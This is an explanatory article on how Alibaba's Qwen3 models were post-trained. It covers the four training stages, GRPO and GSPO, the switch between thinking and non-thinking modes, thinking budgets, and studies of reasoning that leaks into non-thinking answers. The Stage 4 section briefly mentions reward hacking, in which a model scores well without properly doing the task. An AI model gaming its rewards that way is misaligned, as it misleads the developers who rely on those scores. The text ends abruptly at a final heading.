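# How Qwen3 Was Post-Trained: Four Stages, Two Thinking Modes and Distillation into Smaller Models

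## What Qwen3 is and what its post-training was meant to do

Qwen3 is a family of eight large language models that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 29 April 2025. The weights are open, so anyone can download them and run the models on their own hardware, and the Apache 2.0 licence permits modification and commercial use. Ding (2025), in *Alibaba rolls out latest flagship AI model in post-DeepSeek race*, described the launch as part of a rush of Chinese releases that followed the success of DeepSeek, a rival lab with an open reasoning model called R1. In May, the Qwen Team published its account of the training in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

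Each of the eight models has a thinking mode, in which it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and a non-thinking mode, in which it answers straight away. Alibaba had previously offered these behaviours in separate models. Post-training, the phase after a network has learned to predict text, had to combine them in one model and then transfer both to models small enough to run on a phone.

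Six of the models are dense, meaning that every parameter (a number set during training) is used to process every piece of text. They have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and are named by size, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer sends a piece of text through only a few of its many parallel sub-networks, called experts (8 of 128 in these models). Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion of them at a time. The flagship, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion and activates 22 billion. A mixture-of-experts model needs as much memory as a large network, but its computation for each word is closer to that of a much smaller one.

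### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,669 of them. At every step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The software converts the logits into next-token probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If there were only three tokens, with logits of 5, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before computing the probabilities, it divides the logits by a setting called temperature, and a lower temperature makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. At 0.6, the Qwen team's choice for thinking mode, the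 leading token's probability would rise from 87 to 96 per cent. Because the draw is still random, the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Pre-training produces a base model, which is trained to predict the next token in text. For Qwen3, that text was about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions, and may continue a question with more questions. According to Qwen's launch post, Alibaba released base versions such as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base alongside the finished models. Outsiders can therefore compare a model before and after post-training.

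Post-training is everything done to a base model after pretraining. Its methods include instruction tuning, reward modeling, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). An international panel of scientists found that improvements in capability increasingly come from this phase, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*. Qwen3's post-training relies mainly on three methods.

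In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example responses written by people or other models. At each position in an example, training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. After enough examples, the model writes in the same manner, so its writing can only be as good as the examples.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by scoring its responses, without needing example responses to copy. The model writes several responses to a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can compare the final number with a known answer or run the code against a set of tests. Since the program checks only the result, a correct guess earns the same reward as sound reasoning, though this weakness matters less when the answers are hard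 to guess.

In practice, this sort of RL rewards a good chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out, token by token, before its answer. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can build on intermediate results it has written down and correct earlier mistakes. These chains get long, and in most of its tests the Qwen team allowed up to 32,768 tokens of output, the length of a short book.

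Distillation, the third method, trains a smaller model (the student) to behave like a larger one (the teacher). The student can learn from text the teacher has written, which is SFT on text written by a model. It can also learn to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, which give it much more information. In the three-token example above, written text would show only which token the teacher chose, while the probabilities would also show that the second token was a serious alternative and the third was hardly one at all.

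### How the team measured reasoning

Two tests recur throughout the evidence on Qwen3. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong American school students, with two papers a year and 30 problems in all. Every answer is a whole number, so marking is trivial. The Qwen team ran each problem 64 times and reported the average accuracy, so a score for one year's AIME rests on 1,920 attempts. This removes most of the random variation between attempts, but the test still has only 30 problems. Each is worth about 3.3 points, so a lead of five or six points between two models amounts to less than two problems.

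LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark designed to reduce contamination, which is the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Models train on internet text that includes published test questions and their solutions, so a model that appears to reason may be remembering an answer. Jain and colleagues, in *LiveCodeBench* (2024), proposed continually adding new problems so that evaluators can choose recent ones. They also found signs that some models had overfitted to HumanEval, an older and widely used coding test. The Qwen team used version 5 of LiveCodeBench, with problems from October 2024 to February 2025. For thinking mode, the team removed an instruction in the standard prompt to return only the program, so that the model had room to reason.

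AIME offers less protection against test problems appearing in the training data. When Qwen3 came out, the 2024 problems had been public for more than a year and the 2025 problems for less than three months. If the scores for the two years differ, the 2025 score is more reliable.

Both tests usually report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, that problem adds only 0.1 to the pass@1 count. But the chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^64, or about 99.9 per cent, so the same problem adds almost 1 to the pass@64 count. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@64 comes closer to measuring which problems it can solve at all. This difference matters when asking whether a training method gave a model new abilities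 or made it use existing ones more consistently.

### Two models where users wanted one

Before Qwen3, anyone who wanted both quick replies and careful reasoning from Alibaba's open models had to run two of them. Qwen2.5, the general chat family, came out in September 2024, according to the release log in Qwen's code repository. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model, followed in March 2025. Alibaba (2025) described it in *Alibaba Cloud Unveils QwQ-32B* as Qwen2.5-32B with further reinforcement learning.

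On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen team measured 18.9 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the largest open chat model of the older generation, and 79.5 for QwQ-32B, which is less than half as big. But QwQ had no quick setting. Qwen's *QwQ-32B* model card tells users to make sure that every output opens with reasoning, because the model sometimes skipped it and gave worse answers. The card's sample code allows up to 32,768 tokens for a reply to the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". Such long reasoning is useful for a hard proof but wasteful for a customer's question about opening hours, so a company that served both kinds of question had to keep two models loaded and choose between them for each request.

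The Qwen team set two objectives for post-training. The first, which it called "thinking control", was to let users choose whether a single model reasons before answering and cap that reasoning with a thinking budget, a limit on the number of reasoning tokens. In *Alibaba Introduces Qwen3*, Alibaba (2025) presented the family as its first hybrid reasoning models and as the successor to QwQ and Qwen2.5, outperforming QwQ in thinking mode and Qwen2.5 in non-thinking mode.

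The second objective was to limit the cost of post-training the smaller models. These models have their own users, including people who want to run them on personal devices. In *Qwen 3 offers a case study*, Willison (2025) estimated on launch day that the 0.6B and 1.7B models should run on an iPhone and that the 32B would fit on a Mac with 64 gigabytes of memory, with room to spare. Because full reinforcement learning for every size would have been slow and expensive, the team did it only on the largest models and used "strong-to-weak distillation" to transfer the results to the smaller ones. The team said this took about a tenth of the GPU hours (hours of work by the specialised chips that train these models).

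### Two routes through post-training

The eight models therefore split into two groups.

| Route | Dense models | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| All four training stages | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B-A22B |
| Distillation from a larger model | Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |

The four stages for the two large models alternate between SFT and RL:

1. Long chain-of-thought cold start: SFT on long worked solutions, to give the model the habit of reasoning.
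2. Reasoning RL: reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and code.
3. Thinking mode fusion: SFT on a mixture of responses with and without reasoning, to add the non-thinking mode.
4. General RL: reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, such as following instructions and using tools.

The team trained the model to reason before adding the quick mode, so the last two stages risked damaging the reasoning ability developed in the first two.

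Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B then served as teachers for the other six models. Qwen3-8B, for example, learned both its reasoning and its mode switch from a teacher, with no reinforcement learning of its own in the published recipe. The name "Qwen3" therefore covers models trained in different ways, and experimental results from the small models do not automatically carry over to the large ones.

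### The flagship's scores in 2025

In thinking mode, Qwen3-235B-A22B scored 85.7 on AIME'24, 81.5 on AIME'25 and 70.7 on LiveCodeBench v5. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares these scores with those of four rival models of the time, and reports the same model's non-thinking results separately.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, thinking | 85.7 | 81.5 | 70.7 |
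| Qwen3-235B-A22B, non-thinking | 40.1 | 24.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.3 | 79.2 | 63.9 |
| Grok-3-Beta (Think) | 83.9 | 77.3 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0 | 86.7 | 70.4 |

Qwen3 compares well with DeepSeek-R1, the obvious open competitor. It led on 17 of the 23 benchmarks with about a third of the total parameters, and its lead on the more recent AIME was 11.5 points, or between three and four problems. It compares less well with the best closed models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead in both years of AIME, and Qwen3's 0.3-point lead over it on LiveCodeBench is effectively a tie. Qwen3's 71.1 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was the lowest score of the five models. The technical report's comparison also favors Qwen3 slightly by leaving out OpenAI's o4-mini, which at high effort beat the flagship on coding, according to DeepLearning.AI's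 *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*.

The second row of the table is the one relevant to the team's objectives. The same model loses more than half of its AIME'24 score, and over two thirds of its AIME'25 score, when it answers without its separate reasoning. One network did contain both a strong reasoner and an ordinary chat model, and the choice between them made a large difference for the user.

Alibaba's current generation is Qwen4. Its closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, came out in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A small open-weight model followed in December, with four levels of reasoning effort and the option to turn reasoning off, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

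## The four training stages of the largest models

Two models, Qwen3-32B and the flagship, went through all four stages. The Qwen team published the order of the stages, the purpose of each and a few numbers, but left out most of the quantities another lab would need to repeat the work. It probably also left out a technique that kept the flagship's training stable.

### Stage 1: a short cold start

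Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least sometimes, so the cold start gives the base model examples of long reasoning to imitate. The team collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and the sciences, each with a verified answer or a set of code tests, and used two of its older models to turn them into training examples.

The team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to remove questions whose answers are hard to verify, such as those with several parts or requests for general writing. They also removed any question the model could answer correctly without step-by-step reasoning, because they wanted problems that a superficial guess would not solve. They used the same model to label each question by subject, which helped them keep the subjects balanced.

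QwQ-32B then wrote several candidate solutions to each remaining question. If it kept failing on a question, human annotators checked its responses. If at least one attempt succeeded, the team removed any response with a wrong final answer, heavy repetition, obvious guessing, a closing summary that didn't match the reasoning, or an unsuitable change of language or style. The team also removed responses that looked too much like the validation problems, which it had set aside to measure progress.

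Only part of the remaining data was selected for training, and the team advised keeping the number of examples and training steps as low as possible. They wanted this stage to teach the habit of reasoning without yet pushing for high scores, so that reinforcement learning had more room to improve the model. A long cold start would have trained the new models to write like QwQ-32B, which the team wanted them to beat. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* does not give the number of examples, training steps or candidate solutions per question.

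Later work by the same team suggests that a modest cold start is enough. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters from different cold starts. Once the reinforcement learning was stable and ran for long enough, the starting point made little difference to final performance. This result doesn't suggest that a longer cold start would have done harm.

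### Stage 2: reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems

For the second stage, the team wanted questions that had not appeared in the cold start, covered many subfields, and were as hard as possible while still being ones the model could learn from. It collected 3,995, each paired with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. The set can be this small because the model writes new solutions to the same questions throughout training.

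The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to one question, and the verifier gives each response a reward, r. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, which measures how much better or worse it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a group has five responses, only one of which is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is about 0.447. The correct response gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.447, or about +1.79, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.447, or about −0.45. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct response and lowers, less strongly, the probability of the tokens in the others. If four of the five are correct, each of them gets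 only about +0.45 and the wrong one gets about −1.79. The Qwen team has not disclosed its group size, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used groups of five to train smaller Qwen3 models in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*.

When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This helps to explain the team's selection criteria. Questions that the model always or never solves are useless, while a rare success on a hard question gets the largest advantage. Rare successes are easy to miss in a small group, however. If the model solves a question one time in twenty, a group of five responses contains a correct answer only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a group of 64. The team found that many attempts per question helped.

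The Qwen3 Technical Report also found that reusing responses helped. Writing long solutions is slow, so the software generates a large batch, splits it into parts and updates the model after each part. By the later updates, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the responses, so this is called off-policy training. GRPO corrects for the difference by multiplying each token's advantage by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. It also clips this ratio, ignoring any change beyond set limits. With an upper limit of 1.27, for example, a token in a successful response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 27 per cent.

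The team also kept the model's entropy stable or rising steadily, but did not explain how. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its next-token probabilities. If it falls too far, the model writes nearly the same solution every time, the rewards within each group become equal, and learning stops.

Over 170 training steps, the flagship's AIME'24 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1, a gain of four or five problems out of 30. The team reports consistent improvement over a single run, with no need to adjust the settings by hand.

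### The instability behind the smooth run

Two months later, the same team described GRPO very differently. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote that GRPO has severe stability problems in very large models and often ends in "catastrophic and irreversible model collapse". They cited the Qwen3 report for this, although that report describes no collapse. They found that returning to an earlier checkpoint and changing the settings did not rescue a collapsed run.

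They blamed the ratio that GRPO computes for each token. Because each ratio is based on a single sampled token, it adds noise instead of correcting for the change in the model, and the noise builds up over long responses. Mixture-of-experts models have a further problem, because an update can change which experts they activate. After one update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10 per cent of the experts activated for the same response were different. The two probabilities in the ratio then come from partly different sub-networks, so the ratio can fluctuate widely even if the model has barely changed.

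To make GRPO work on these models, the team had "previously employed" a technique called Routing Replay. The software records which experts the old model used for each token and makes the updated model use the same ones when it computes the ratio. The technical report never mentions Routing Replay, but it was very likely part of the smooth run. Although Zheng and colleagues did not name the models they had trained this way, they called the technique essential for GRPO on mixture-of-experts models, and the flagship is one. Anyone who follows the published description without it may get a very different result. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a plain GRPO run on a mixture-of-experts model collapsed at step 10. Qwen3-32B avoids this problem because it has no experts to switch between.

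The July paper's solution, Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), uses one ratio for the whole response. It divides the response's probability under the current model by its probability under the old one, then takes the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. The result is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a few erratic tokens matter much less. GSPO also clips whole responses, with limits of 0.0003 below and 0.0004 above 1, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 for GRPO in the same experiment. GSPO discarded about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, but the model still improved faster for the same amount of computation, even though the GRPO run used Routing Replay. The team used GSPO to train its latest Qwen3 models as of July 2025.

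Researchers still disagree about why such runs fail. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports that, in a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO worked about equally well with and without its new ratio, which suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) attributes the failures mostly to differences in routing between generation and training. Labs usually generate responses with one piece of software and train with another, and the two can choose different experts for the same token.

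The Qwen team later partly changed its mind. In December 2025, in the paper that also compared cold starts, Zheng and colleagues defended token-level training as a good approximation when the old and new models are close. If each token's ratio is 1 plus a small number, the product of the ratios is roughly 1 plus the sum of those small numbers, so treating tokens separately loses little. But when they reused batches for several updates, as the Qwen3 team had done, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay to keep training stable. Five months earlier, the team had presented GSPO as a way to do without Routing Replay.

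### Stage 3: adding answers without reasoning

To add the non-thinking mode, the team returned to SFT, with a chat template that marks which examples contain reasoning and which do not.

For the examples with reasoning, the team had the Stage 2 model generate several responses to each Stage 1 question and kept only those that passed a check, a method called rejection sampling. This was meant to preserve the gains from reinforcement learning. Reusing QwQ-32B's old solutions would have trained the model to imitate a weaker one, since Qwen3-32B was more than four points ahead of QwQ-32B on AIME'24 by the end of Stage 2. Training on the model's own solutions changes it much less because it already gives them a high probability.

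The examples without reasoning covered a wider range of work, including code, mathematics, instruction following, creative writing, question answering and role-play. The team checked their quality against automatically generated checklists and added more translation tasks to help with languages with little training data. It has not disclosed who or what wrote the answers in these examples, how many examples of each kind it used, or in what proportion it mixed them.

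### Stage 4: reinforcement learning on general tasks

The team grouped the 20-odd kinds of task in this stage under five abilities:

- **Instruction following:** meeting a user's requirements on content, format and length.
- **Format following:** obeying the mode switch and keeping the reasoning separate from the answer.
- **Preference alignment:** giving helpful, engaging and natural replies to open-ended questions.
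- **Agent ability:** calling tools correctly. During training the model worked through complete multi-step tasks and received real results from the tools.
- **Specialised scenarios:** for example, answering from retrieved documents without inventing facts.

Few of these tasks have a single correct answer to check against, so the team used three kinds of reward. Rule-based rewards suit requirements that a program can check, such as whether a reply has exactly three paragraphs. For other tasks, the team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to score the response against a reference answer. This helps when a correct answer can take many forms. A strict program might reject "the mid-1640s" if the reference is "about 1645", but a language model can treat the two as equivalent. For open-ended requests, such as a letter of condolence, the team trained a separate reward model on human preference data to score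 each response.

The team considers well-designed rules precise enough to prevent reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task properly. A learned reward model is usually easier to exploit because it only estimates what people would prefer. How much this matters for Qwen3 depends on the weight given to each reward. The team has not published those weights or the full list of tasks, and it did not name the training algorithm for this stage.

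The *Qwen3 Technical Report* uses "alignment" narrowly, and its alignment benchmarks test instruction following, writing and how well people would like the replies. Neither its main text nor its appendix describes a reward for refusing harmful requests or a test of whether the models refuse them. It mentions safety only as one of the labels the team attached to pre-training text. The preference data may have included refusals, and the team may have done safety training that it did not publish. The *Alibaba Transparency Report*, by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, gave Alibaba credit for describing its training stages and target abilities, but zero on all nine indicators for risks, risk testing and safety measures in post-training. A developer could earn some of those points by stating that it took no such measures, but the assessors found no such statement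 from Alibaba.

### What the later stages gained and cost

The team tested Qwen3-32B after each of the last three stages. These are some of its scores in thinking mode:

| Benchmark | What it tests | After Stage 2 | After Stage 3 | After Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard | Human preference | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA (in-house) | Spotting false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |
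| ToolUse (in-house) | Calling tools | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| BFCL v3 | Calling tools | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
| AIME'24 | Mathematics | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | Programming | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |

The model became much better at doing what users ask. Its score on IFEval, a public test of this skill, rose by 12 points, 5.4 of them in Stage 3. The reasoning examples in that stage all answered problems in mathematics, code, logic and science, so that stage's gain probably came from the examples without reasoning and carried over into thinking mode.

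The evidence for improved tool use is weaker. Scores rose by 22.2 points on ToolUse, an in-house benchmark, but by only 1.3 on BFCL v3, a public test of a similar ability. Four of the 13 benchmarks in the team's full comparison are in-house, and Stanford CRFM noted that they do not seem to be public. Outsiders cannot tell whether the in-house tests measure things that BFCL misses or resemble the team's training tasks more closely.

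The model got slightly worse at the hardest reasoning. Its AIME'24 score fell by 2.4 points, or less than one problem out of 30. Most of the drop came in Stage 3, even though the team had trained the model on its own solutions to prevent this. With 64 attempts per problem, chance could shift the difference between two scores by about a point, so it could explain the half-point drop in Stage 4 but is less likely to explain the total. LiveCodeBench fell by 2.7 points over the same two stages. The team conjectured that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised ability on complex problems, and chose to accept the loss for the sake of versatility. It published no experiment to test that explanation, such as a run with fewer general tasks.

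The comparison also covers only one model. The flagship went through the same stages, and its AIME'24 score rose from 85.1 after Stage 2 to 85.7 at the end, so the broader training did not visibly harm its mathematics. Its programming ability may still have declined, but the team did not publish its intermediate scores on other tests.

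## Switching modes and limiting the thinking

Users of Qwen3 can choose a mode by typing a flag into the conversation, and developers can fix the mode with a setting in the software that runs the model. Both methods work through the chat template, which formats the conversation as a single text for the model to continue. In thinking mode, the model reasons inside a think block before it answers, while in non-thinking mode the block is left empty.

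### Flags and settings

The flags `/think` and `/no_think` can go in a user message or in the system message, where a developer puts standing instructions. In Stage 3, the team added the flags to its training examples so that the model would learn to reason after `/think` and leave the think block empty after `/no_think`. The team left the flag out of some thinking examples, which made thinking the default. In longer training conversations, it inserted several flags at random, and the response always followed the last one.

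Qwen's model card for Qwen3-4B gives a three-turn example. The user first asks how many r's are in "strawberries" without adding a flag, so the model reasons and then answers. The second message asks the same about "blueberries" and ends with `/no_think`, so the model writes an empty think block and answers directly. The user then types "Really? /think" and the model reasons again. If the user had typed only "Really?", the latest flag would still have been the `/no_think` in the second message, and the model should have answered without reasoning.

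The template removes old think blocks from the history, so by the third turn the model's input includes its two earlier answers but not the reasoning behind the first. This keeps long conversations short enough to process, but the model has to work out again anything it left out of its visible answer.

The setting `enable_thinking=False` is stricter than the flags. It makes the template put the empty think block into the prompt, so the model starts directly with the answer. With a flag, the model has to write the empty block itself and can get it wrong. The setting also overrides the flags, so a user who types `/think` gets no think block. It suits developers who need every reply to be quick, while the flags suit chat programs where users choose the mode for each message.

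The downloadable Qwen3 models think by default, but Qianwen, the hosted service for Qwen models, turns Qwen3's thinking off by default. For thinking mode, Qwen recommends sampling from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability. For non-thinking mode, it recommends 80 per cent. Qwen also warns developers against always picking the most likely token in thinking mode, because the model can then repeat itself endlessly.

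To test the flags, the team built ThinkFollow, an in-house set of multi-turn conversations with flags inserted at random. Qwen3-32B scored 88.7 after Stage 3 and 98.9 after Stage 4, which rewarded correct switching. If the score is the percentage of replies in the right mode, errors fell from about one reply in nine to one in ninety. The test closely resembles the training data, so it may overstate how well the flags work in ordinary conversations. It also measures only whether the model picks the right mode. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes no check on the text after an empty think block, so a reply that left the block empty and then reasoned at length in the visible answer would presumably pass.

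### Cutting the reasoning short

The thinking budget is a way to get some reasoning without paying for all of it. It works as follows:

1. The user sets a limit, for example 4,000 tokens.
2. The software counts the tokens in the think block as the model writes them. If the model finishes reasoning before the limit, it answers as usual.
3. If the count reaches the limit, the software stops the model, even in the middle of a calculation.
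4. The software adds a sentence in the first person about the user's limited time and the need to "give the solution based on the thinking directly now". It then closes the think block.
5. The model continues from there and writes an answer based on its unfinished reasoning.

In this procedure, the model does not receive the limit in advance, so it starts a problem the same way with a budget of 4,000 tokens as with 32,000 and cannot plan a shorter solution. The limit covers only the think block, so the visible answer can still be long.

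The team did not train the model to answer from unfinished reasoning. It attributes this ability to Stage 3, where the model learned to answer after full reasoning and after none, and so could also handle the cases in between. This is plausible, but a model that had never seen an empty think block might also answer if the preceding text included a statement that an answer was due. Testing the Stage 2 model with the same budgets would have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the team published no such comparison.

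The published evidence that budgets work comes from the flagship's scores on four benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science, which all rise smoothly as the budget grows. The team expects further gains beyond 32,000 tokens but left testing this for future work. The scores are averages over many problems, so they don't show that a little more thinking always makes an individual answer a little better. If the software stops an attempt just before the decisive step, the answer may be no better than a guess.

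### When thinking is worth the cost

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, ran Qwen3-8B in both modes on AIME'24, MATH500 (500 easier competition problems) and GPQA (the graduate-level science test). The last column of this table shows how many extra tokens thinking used for each extra correct answer.

| Benchmark | Thinking | Non-thinking | Extra tokens per extra correct answer |
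|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 34,500 |
| AIME'24 | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 18,600 |
| GPQA | 59.1%, 7,451 tokens | 47.9%, 1,365 tokens | 54,300 |

On a hundred MATH500 problems, thinking would use about 343,000 more tokens and get ten more answers right. On a hundred problems as hard as AIME, it would use 733,000 more tokens and get 39 more right. Each extra correct answer takes about half as many extra tokens on the harder test, because the quick mode already solves most of the easier problems.

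On AIME'24, Qwen3 uses about 18,000 tokens per correct answer with thinking and 16,900 without, counting the tokens in wrong answers too. Thinking therefore solves more than twice as many problems with nearly the same number of tokens per correct answer. On MATH500, it uses about 4,700 tokens per correct answer with thinking and 1,200 without.

The Qwen team reports higher scores for Qwen3-8B in both modes, but the gaps between the modes are similar. The gap is 10 points on MATH500, the same as in the independent test, and 47 points on AIME'24, compared with 39 in the independent test. Judging by the token counts, a budget of 4,000 tokens would probably interrupt most attempts at an AIME problem, while many MATH500 solutions would finish in time.

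Thinking makes little difference on everyday requests. The final Qwen3-32B scored 93.8 with thinking and 92.8 without on Arena-Hard, the human-preference test, and 85.0 and 83.2 on following instructions. In tool use, thinking raised the score by 7.3 points on BFCL, the public test, but lowered it by one point on the team's in-house test.

Thinking can also make results worse. On RULER, a test of finding information in long documents, the flagship averaged 95.0 without thinking and 92.2 with it. The other five models tested also averaged 1.7 to 5 points lower with thinking, though the smallest, Qwen3-4B, did slightly better with it on the longest documents. The team suspects that the reasoning interferes with retrieval. It also limited thinking to 8,192 tokens in this test, so interrupted reasoning may account for some of the loss.

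The difference is larger on LengthCtrl, an in-house test that asks for creative writing of a given length. Qwen3-32B scored 87.3 without thinking and 73.5 with it. The team did not explain why.

These results favour non-thinking mode for chat, finding information in long documents and writing to a word limit. Thinking mode is worth the extra time for hard mathematics, difficult programming and science questions, especially when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

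### Reasoning outside the think block

In non-thinking mode, the model sometimes reasons in the visible answer instead, which is known as mode leakage. Wang and colleagues give an example from AIME'24 in which Qwen3-8B left the think block empty, began a step-by-step solution, wrote "Wait", rejected its own result and finished with 51. The correct answer was 113, which the model found in thinking mode.

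Wang and colleagues counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all of each model's answers. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B used them 83,703 times in thinking mode and 646 times in non-thinking mode, a drop of more than 99 per cent. In non-thinking mode, it also used them 184 times on AIME'24. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older chat model with no thinking mode, never used them, and its answers on AIME'24 were less than half as long.

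They also had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judge the answers of Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B. It found reasoning in 92 to 100 per cent of the non-thinking answers. These rates are less worrying than they sound, because any worked solution to a mathematics problem contains reasoning. The prompt in the AIME example above also tells the model to "reason step by step", wording that Qwen recommends for mathematics benchmarks, so a model that shows its working is following instructions.

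The order of training affects how much reasoning leaks into non-thinking answers. Using 20,000 examples, Wang and colleagues compared mixing both modes from the start with teaching reasoning first and adding the non-thinking examples later, as the Qwen team had done. Teaching reasoning first shortened the average non-thinking answer from 2,214 to 870 tokens on MATH500 and from 5,654 to 1,847 on AIME'24. They suggest that when the modes are mixed, the long reasoning examples dominate and the model doesn't properly learn to be brief, but they have not tested this explanation. Their experiments used Qwen2.5 and Llama models, so the results support the Qwen team's choice of order but don't measure how much it helped Qwen3.

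Reducing leakage can make answers worse. Wang and colleagues' final recipe combined reasoning-first training with 140,000 examples instead of 80,000. On MATH500, it nearly halved the length of non-thinking answers and cut the number of reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics, it also halved the length, but accuracy fell from 81.0 to 60.6 per cent, apparently because much of the original accuracy had come from the leaked reasoning.

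### Training the quick mode to think

Researchers often try to improve the quick mode's answers with reinforcement learning, without adding the extra computation that thinking requires. When Zhu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 0.17 to 0.43. But the average answer also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflection words rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The original model scored 0.74 in thinking mode, so the training might simply have brought back some of the reasoning that the quick mode normally suppresses.

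To test this, they looked at the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer as it processes a token. They ran the original model on the same text, once as thinking and once as non-thinking, and found eight directions at each layer that captured much of the difference. Then, while the trained model was writing its answers, they reset its activations along only those directions to the original model's values. This removed 75 per cent of the improvement, so most of it depended on the part of the network's activity that separates the two modes.

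Another of their experiments supports this conclusion. Without further training, they exaggerated the changes that training had made to the model's parameters. The model then began to write the marker that closes a think block, even though the template had already closed the block. The original model had never written this marker in 1,260 non-thinking answers. When they tripled the changes, the model wrote it in 51 per cent of answers, usually near the end, where it appears in thinking mode. Accuracy peaked at 0.72 and never exceeded the original thinking score.

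Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, found much the same with three models, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and three training methods. At one layer, they took the direction from the average non-thinking activation to the average thinking activation. Pushing the untrained models along this direction reproduced 92 to 110 per cent of the best gain from training. In nine trained versions that had improved, undoing the shift removed 42 to 79 per cent of the gains. Pushing along a random direction had almost no effect. The share varies a lot, but both studies show that a rising score in non-thinking mode is weak evidence that a model has learned to solve new problems.

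These studies trained the released models further, so they don't show how much leakage Alibaba's own training caused. In Stage 4, Qwen3-32B's non-thinking score on AIME'24 rose only from 28.5 to 31.0, so an effect of this size is unlikely there.

Whether leakage is a fault depends on why the user turned thinking off. A company that pays by the token and promises fast replies needs short answers, and a thinking budget doesn't help because it counts only the tokens inside the think block. Software that hides the think block will still show customers any false starts in the answer. For someone who just wants a correct solution, the extra reasoning is harmless and often useful.

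It may be possible to make answers both shorter and more accurate. In *Path-Lock Expert*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each layer two copies of its main processing block, one for each mode, with the flag selecting which copy to use. They compared this design with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Non-thinking accuracy on AIME'24 rose from 35.3 to 44.7 per cent, while the average answer shrank from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens. Thinking mode did about as well as before. The model is larger, but each token needs no more computation.

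### Two models, then one again

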